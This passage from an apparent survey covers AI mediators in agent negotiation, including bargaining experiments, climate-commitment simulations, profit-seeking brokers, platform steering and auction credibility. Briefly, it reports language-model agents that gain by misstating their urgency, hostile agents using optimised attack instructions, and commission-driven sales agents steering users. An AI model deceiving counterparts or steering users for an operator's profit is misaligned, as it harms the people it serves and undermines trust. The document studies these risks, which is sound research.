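Impatience had a much larger effect on who got the profit. The buyer's share was 71% when only the seller was impatient and 40% when only the buyer was. In theory, the gap should have been larger, at 91% versus 13%. To get a quick deal without favouring one side, a mediator should therefore make delay equally costly for both.

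Asking the agents how urgently they need a deal would be risky because they may gain by misstating their urgency. When a seller's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt told both the seller's and the buyer's agents that it was 0.9. The buyer's agent had no reason to doubt this number, but on a real platform it might learn to ignore such statements.

### Public or private talks

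The experiments with AI agents differ in who can read the messages. Customers and businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* write to each other separately, while participants in the mediated talks described next hear everything. Neither experiment varies this alone. The closest controlled evidence is the laboratory study with human players, where private reports to a computer mediator made weak players more honest but did not make peace more common.

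### A mediator that decides when to speak

The mediators described so far follow fixed procedures. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested one that listens to a group and chooses when and how to step in. The six test cases came from Harvard Law School's negotiation training and included a dispute between a drug company and a health insurer over the price and coverage of a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the participants, each with its own ranking of the options on every topic. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 played the mediator. The mediator could only talk, so the participants could ignore it.

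The generic mediator had two simple prompts, one for deciding whether to speak and one for deciding what to say. The skilled mediator first looked for four kinds of trouble: clashing views of the facts, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication. If the trouble seemed urgent enough, the mediator drafted three responses and used the one it rated best.

Liu and colleagues used five measures:

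- **Consensus change** is the average agreement in the last ten turns minus the average in the first ten. GPT-4.1 scored each pair of participants between 0 and 1 on matters such as shared goals and acceptance of the proposed terms.
- **Topic-level efficiency** is the change in agreement on a topic divided by the number of turns that mention it.
- **Response latency** is how long the mediator takes to speak after agreement drops by more than 0.1.
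- **Mediator effectiveness** compares the trend in agreement over the five turns after an intervention with the trend over the five turns before.
- **Mediator intelligence** is a score from 1 to 5 for how well an intervention addresses the four kinds of trouble.

The table gives the average consensus change, in percentage points, over 30 conversations in each case.

| How participants behaved | No mediator | Generic mediator | Skilled mediator |
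|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The skilled mediator helped most when participants competed, raising agreement by 3.6 points more than the generic one. It also reacted about four times as fast. But when participants avoided difficult topics and settled the easy ones first, results were worse with either mediator than with none. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming.

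Speed alone doesn't explain the gain. In a comparison of models on one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was the fastest skilled mediator and raised agreement by 4.7 points, while the slowest, o4-mini, raised it by 9.3. The quality scores don't explain it either. Among competing participants, the two mediators scored almost the same for intelligence, 4.3 and 4.2, and the generic one had the higher effectiveness score, 1.75% against 0.59%. Effectiveness is a doubtful measure, because agreement that has just fallen may recover without help, and if a mediator steps in at that moment, the recovery is counted as its effect.

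The consensus score is more reliable, because human raters agreed with it in 91% of comparisons between two passages. But it measures how far the participants seem to agree, and an agent can agree to a deal that is bad for it. The results therefore show that a skilled mediator can bring competing parties closer to agreement, but not that the parties gained from it.

### Bargaining over the climate

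*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulation in which learning agents can make binding commitments. Each agent runs one of 27 regions of the world economy. In every five-year step, it chooses how much to save and trade, and how far to cut emissions. Each region pays for its own cuts, while all regions share the benefit of a cooler climate.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes two protocols for negotiating before each step. In bilateral negotiation, each region sends every other region a proposal with the rate of emission cuts it promises and the rate it requests in return, which the other region accepts or rejects. The software then prevents a region from choosing a rate below the highest in any deal it is part of. In the second protocol, the Basic Club, regions propose a common minimum rate for a club. Members must meet that minimum,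 and regions that stay out face tariffs proportional to their shortfall.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhang, Williams and colleagues report that both protocols greatly reduced warming compared with no negotiation, with a minor drop in production. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, proposed a club protocol with border tariffs, which led to warming comparable to that in standard middle-range climate scenarios.

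Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux at Orange tested the default negotiation in *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (2023), a year after their mobile-network experiment. Negotiation reduced warming over a century from 5.8 degrees to 3.0, but it also reduced the regions' total reward from 165.5 to 152.9. No region gained, and the worst-affected lost 27%.

They couldn't explain why self-interested agents accepted this. Part of the reason may be the rule that the highest rate a region accepts is the one that counts. A region with only a 5% chance of accepting each of 26 proposals will still accept at least one 74% of the time, and a single demanding proposal is enough to set its rate. Exports also fell almost to zero, so part of the loss may have come from lost trade.

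### How binding should a proposal be?

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) used similar two-way proposals with four identical countries and varied the penalty for breaking a commitment. The table shows the range over three runs. Rewards are negative because they count costs, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Penalty | Total reward, before penalties | Each country's average effort in accepted deals (0 to 1) |
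|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 0.00 to 0.32 |

Without a penalty, the countries did worse than under a simple policy of equal effort, which scored −87.1. With a low penalty, they did better than under that policy, although they still broke some commitments. A medium penalty ended the violations. Under the high penalty, countries avoided ambitious deals, and at least one accepted none. A mediator that relies on voluntary deals has to keep its penalties moderate, because agents can avoid fines by refusing to commit.

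RICE-N has no mediator. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose adding a central body that would recommend deals, check whether regions report their data truthfully and estimate whether each could keep its promises, but would not enforce anything. They haven't tested the idea.

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues' results suggest that recommendations would achieve little on their own, because even deals countries had accepted did little without a penalty. Verification looks more useful, since regions can't penalise a broken promise they don't know about. Heitzig and colleagues avoid giving the body enforcement powers, partly because countries would have to trust it and its interests might differ from theirs.

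## Whose welfare does the mediator serve, and what if it is not neutral?

Most results so far assume a mediator that is designed to benefit the agents, knows enough to help them and follows its own rules. Researchers usually build these qualities in. In Ng and Shen's market simulation, hostile agents with instructions optimised for attack cut honest agents' payoffs by 13.3%, but the simulation software ran the mediator, which had nothing to gain from any trade. On a real platform, the mediator has an owner, who may gain from the trades.

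A mediator with its own interests may know everything it needs and use that knowledge against the agents. A mediator that knows too little can do only limited harm if agents are free to refuse it, as they were in the restaurant game. One that can't bind itself loses tools that depend on commitment, such as walking away from a dispute when both sides claim to be strong.

### A broker that wants a profit

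Hajiaghayi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), in *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker*, study a buyer and a seller who can trade only through a broker. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the party concerned knows the figure. Because both sides have a reason to misstate their figures, even the best benevolent mediator can arrange a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A broker that pays the seller one price and charges the buyer a higher one does best to wait for a gap of 1/2. If $t$ is the smallest gap at which trade happens, the average gain is

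$$\int_t^1 d(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{1}{6} - \frac{t^2}{2} + \frac{t^3}{3},$$

where $d$ is the gap between value and cost. Trading whenever the gap is positive would yield 1/6. The benevolent mediator achieves 84% of that, and the buyer and seller keep all of it. The broker achieves 50% and takes half of it as profit, which leaves the two traders with 25%.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising broker preserves at least half of the possible gains when values and costs are spread evenly over any two ranges. With other distributions, the broker can destroy almost all of those gains.

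### A ban that raises the total and hurts one side

A mediator with no interest of its own can still leave an agent worse off if it maximizes only the total payoff. Madmon and Tennenholtz show this in a game where two companies choose which bargaining agent to deploy. Each can use a strong model or a cheap one, and company 2 can also buy a tool that looks up market prices. Company 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

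| | 1: strong | 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **2: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **2: strong, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **2: cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other company chooses, company 1 does best with the cheap model and company 2 does best with the cheap model plus the tool, so each gets 3.90. The tool costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to what the companies produce together, but company 2 buys it because it raises company 2's share from 45% to 53%.

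If the platform bans the tool, both companies still choose cheap models. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. Company 1's share rises from 3.90 to 4.62, while company 2's falls from 3.90 to 3.85. Company 2 would vote against the ban, so the platform would have to impose it.

But a small payment could secure consent to the ban. If company 1 gave company 2 0.10 of its gain, the companies would get 4.52 and 3.95, and both would prefer the ban to the tool. The platform could also have both companies use strong models without the tool, which gives 3.91 and 4.23 and needs no payment. But it would then have to dictate their models as well, because either company would gain by switching to a cheap one, and the total would be 8.14 instead of 8.47.

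A mediator that imposes its rule can skip the compensation, but this also removes a check on its figures, because a company that expects to lose cannot refuse. If the mediator asks for consent instead, company 2 could exaggerate its loss to get a larger payment. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a rise in total welfare may not justify the sacrifice, and suggest requiring that nobody end up worse off or penalising large individual losses.

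### The same game with real bargaining data

Their case study replaces the invented payoffs with the average scores of language-model agents that bargained with each other under dozens of market conditions. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models, and Alice's agent makes the first offer. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives Alice a payoff of about 0.047 and Bob about 0.026.

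| | Total welfare | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.073 | |
| Platform allows only Gemini models | 0.082 | +11.26% |
| Platform recommends models and offers vouchers | 0.095 | +29.6% |

In the voucher scheme, the platform draws one of five pairs of models at random, recommends one model to each person and pays a voucher only if both follow the advice. The vouchers cost 0.0073 on average, and a platform that subtracts this cost is still about 20% better off. About 93% of the voucher money goes to one side.

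Both improvements are in total welfare. Each person does better by following the recommendation than by switching alone, but may not do better than without the platform. The benefit of the restriction to Gemini also depends on which Gemini models are allowed. Madmon and Tennenholtz had to exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash because including it creates a second equilibrium with lower welfare than having no restriction. A platform that sells models also has a commercial reason to restrict customers to its own, whether or not this helps them.

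No one chose a model in this study, so the gains are what game theory predicts from the bargaining data. The models are also several generations old.

### Which cooperative outcome is fair?

Agents can often cooperate in several ways that are all better for everyone than failing to cooperate, but they disagree about which to choose. Suppose plan X gives agent A 4 points and agent B 1, plan Y gives each of them 2, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Three reasonable rules for choosing an outcome would each lead to a different one.

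| Rule | Choice | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Plan X | 4 | 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off agent | Plan Y | 2 | 2 |
| Highest product of the two payoffs | Coin flip between X and Y | 3 | 1.5 |

All three rules are impartial, in that swapping the agents' names would change nothing. In the message-format game, where the payoffs are symmetric, the coin flip satisfies every impartial rule. When the payoffs are asymmetric, impartial rules select different outcomes.

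Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when different companies train agents separately for lopsided games. They took two learning methods that usually produce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even between agents trained apart, and tried them on a repeated game like the one above and on a grid game in which two players collect coins. Agents trained apart did slightly worse than agents trained together when they shared a welfare rule, and much worse when their rules differed. In the coin game, some agents treated play that was fair under the other's rule as defection and punished it.

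Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several rules and switch when they notice the other agent following a different one. In the repeated game, coordination failed only if the two agents had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts two rules is at a disadvantage against an agent that accepts only one, because it will end up following that agent's favourite.

A mediator can prevent the breakdown by announcing a plan, but it also decides how to divide the gains. Agent B would accept even plan X, since 1 point is better than none, so its consent doesn't show that the plan is fair. If the mediator asked each agent which rules it accepts and chose from the overlap, an agent that named only its favourite would benefit.

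A language model left to pick the plan may favor the one with the highest total welfare. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites evidence that language models allocating resources over long tasks often put efficiency ahead of equality.

### People outside the bargain

The total depends on whom the mediator counts. In the two-product market where language-model firms learned to specialise, dividing the market completely raises the firms' combined profit by 711 a round. It also raises prices, which costs buyers 889 a round if the market's demand formula reflects what the goods are worth to them. A mediator that counted only the firms would therefore report a gain of 711 from helping them cooperate, even though the combined welfare of firms and buyers fell by 178.

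The tool ban can likewise turn from a net gain into a net loss when outsiders are counted. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the tool's cost of 0.91 as compute and engineering expense. If more than about 73% of it were instead profit for the tool's maker, the ban would take more from the maker than it gave to the two companies. They suggest adding outsiders like the maker to the game as players. The mediator would still need to know who these outsiders are and what they stand to lose, and nobody bargains on their behalf.

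### Platforms that earn money by steering

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform that learns how to rank six sellers for an AI shopping agent. The platform could rank by quality, by what sellers paid, or by a mixture of the two. Sellers could also learn how much to pay and how heavily to embellish their descriptions. Buyer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and by 37.1% when the sellers learned too.

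When only the sellers learned and the platform ranked by quality, buyer surplus rose by 9.6%. Better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on promotion, so embellishment drew the agent toward good products. When the platform ranked by payment, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

The size of the harm is uncertain. The shopping agent was a formula with fixed biases, and its preference for products near the top of the list alone was enough to cause a 29.4% loss. Affonso based that preference on measurements of real models, but the stronger models in *Magentic Marketplace* showed little of it in a short list. The simulated platform also earned money only from sellers' payments and had no competitor, so it lost nothing by serving buyers badly.

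Experiments with real language models also find steering. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) offered simulated travellers the same holiday package with two different messages, one from a sales agent that knew it earned commission and one with only the facts. The sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points among travellers running on a Qwen model and by about 3 points among those running on a Llama model. Liu used cases where the traveller was close to undecided, so the average effect across all bookings would be smaller. The factual message made no attempt to persuade, so the comparison also mixes steering with ordinary salesmanship.

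The effect on people can be much larger. Liu describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 participants chose e-books, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. Participants picked a sponsored book 61.2% of the time through a language model and 22.4% through ordinary search. Most didn't notice the steering.

Paid content in the tools that agents use is still rare. In a November 2026 survey of 101,363 open servers that offer such tools, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026, *Ads for Agents*) found evidence of advertising on 0.57%. Among the ads that servers returned, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Even when an ad is labeled, the user may not see the label, because it is text that the agent's model can leave out of its answer.

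### Is a language model an even-handed judge?

A language model may favour one side even if its operator earns nothing from the result. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) warns that biases learned from human text could prevent an AI mediator from being neutral, especially in disputes between cultures. *BiasScope* (2026) lists biases in models that judge answers, including a preference for detailed explanations even when they contain errors. If a mediator shares that preference, a company could gain an advantage with an agent that writes longer arguments.

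One way to look for such bias is to swap the parties and see whether the verdict changes. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does this with countries in political conflicts. A second model compares each pair of answers and identifies which country any inconsistency favours, and human annotators check a sample. A platform could test its mediator the same way by submitting each dispute twice, the second time with the names exchanged. This would detect favouritism toward a name, but not toward a style of argument, because each party keeps its style when the names are exchanged.

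### Published rules and audits

Publishing the rules isn't enough if nobody can check that the mediator follows them. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid without seeing it, so the auctioneer can overstate it. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, let human sellers do this in a laboratory. In theory, sellers should have charged winners their full bid, and the two buyers should have protected themselves by bidding half of what the item was worth.

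Sellers often overcharged, but usually by less than they could have. Buyers bid 83% of the item's value on average, compared with 101% when the seller couldn't cheat. When Dianat and Freer removed the written rules, both sides behaved more as the theory predicts. The rules therefore restrained people somewhat even without verification, which Dianat and Freer attribute to a dislike of breaking rules. Written rules alone may not restrain a program that sets prices to maximise revenue.

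Better auction design can make cheating by the operator visible, but it involves a trade-off. In *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026) study markets for shared computing and network capacity. They prove that, under broad conditions, no one-shot sealed-bid auction can maximize revenue, make honest bidding the best strategy whatever others bid, and also leave the operator no profitable way to cheat undetected. In their numerical examples, the operator gained little by cheating. Altering prices gained it at most about 0.02% of total welfare, and inventing bidders gained it between 0.9% and 2.2%.

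The operator can remove the temptation by broadcasting the bids to everyone, if participants can also check that every bidder is real. Sending the revenue to somebody else also works, unless the operator owns even a small stake in the recipient. Secret deals are harder to prevent. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that an auctioneer and one bidder may profit from a private arrangement despite public announcements.

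Broadcasting everything would also stop some useful mediators from working. In the dispute over the pie, the mediator keeps the peace by hiding which side is weak, and a public log would reveal it. An independent auditor could read the log in confidence, but the parties would then have to trust the auditor too.

Liu's audit method compares two messages about the same product, so it can measure a biased sales pitch but would miss the steering described in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). There, a platform asks customers mainly about features where its preferred product does well. The final recommendation can follow from the customer's answers and still be wrong for the customer. A useful log would therefore need to include the questions the platform chose to ask.

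Correcting biased outputs also leaves the operator's motive in place. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes this argument about developers who profit from keeping users engaged, and calls for independent review of how they train and evaluate their systems. The argument also applies to a mediator that earns commission, because its operator still has a financial motive when deciding on each later update.

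Users can counter the influence of sponsorship themselves with a short prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a prompt of about thirty tokens asking for a comparison table removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The method also depends on the user suspecting a problem, and the table can't include products that the platform never supplied.

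### Leaving, and rival mediators

The right to leave a mediator guarantees agents only what they could get without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 through the mediator and 1 without it. If the mediator charged each agent a fee of 0.99, both would still stay, because they would be left with 1.01. The mediator would then keep nearly everything they gain from cooperating.

Agents that can deal only through the mediator are more exposed. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) studies an intermediary that decides which bids reach a seller. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller dealing directly would ask 0.50 and earn 0.25 on average. With the intermediary, the seller still does best to ask 0.50, but the intermediary adds 0.25. The buyer then pays 0.75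 and buys half as often, so the seller's average revenue falls to 0.125. For some other distributions of the buyer's value, the seller loses almost all of its revenue.

Ignoring the mediator some of the time protects users only partly. In Affonso's simulation, buyers who overruled half of the shopping agent's recommendations still lost 15.1% of their surplus.

Competition between mediators should push fees down, but researchers have argued for this more than they have tested it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes agents that answer to users instead of platforms. It concedes that no one yet knows how to keep an agent loyal and that the companies building such agents may change course. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) argues that large platforms have a strong reason to obstruct these agents, because the agents would complete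 tasks without showing users ads.

Competition also creates a coordination problem. Two agents can cooperate through a mediator only if both use it. If agent A prefers one mediator and agent B prefers its rival, they have the same problem as the two companies that couldn't agree on a message format, unless the two mediators agree to carry out each other's delegations.
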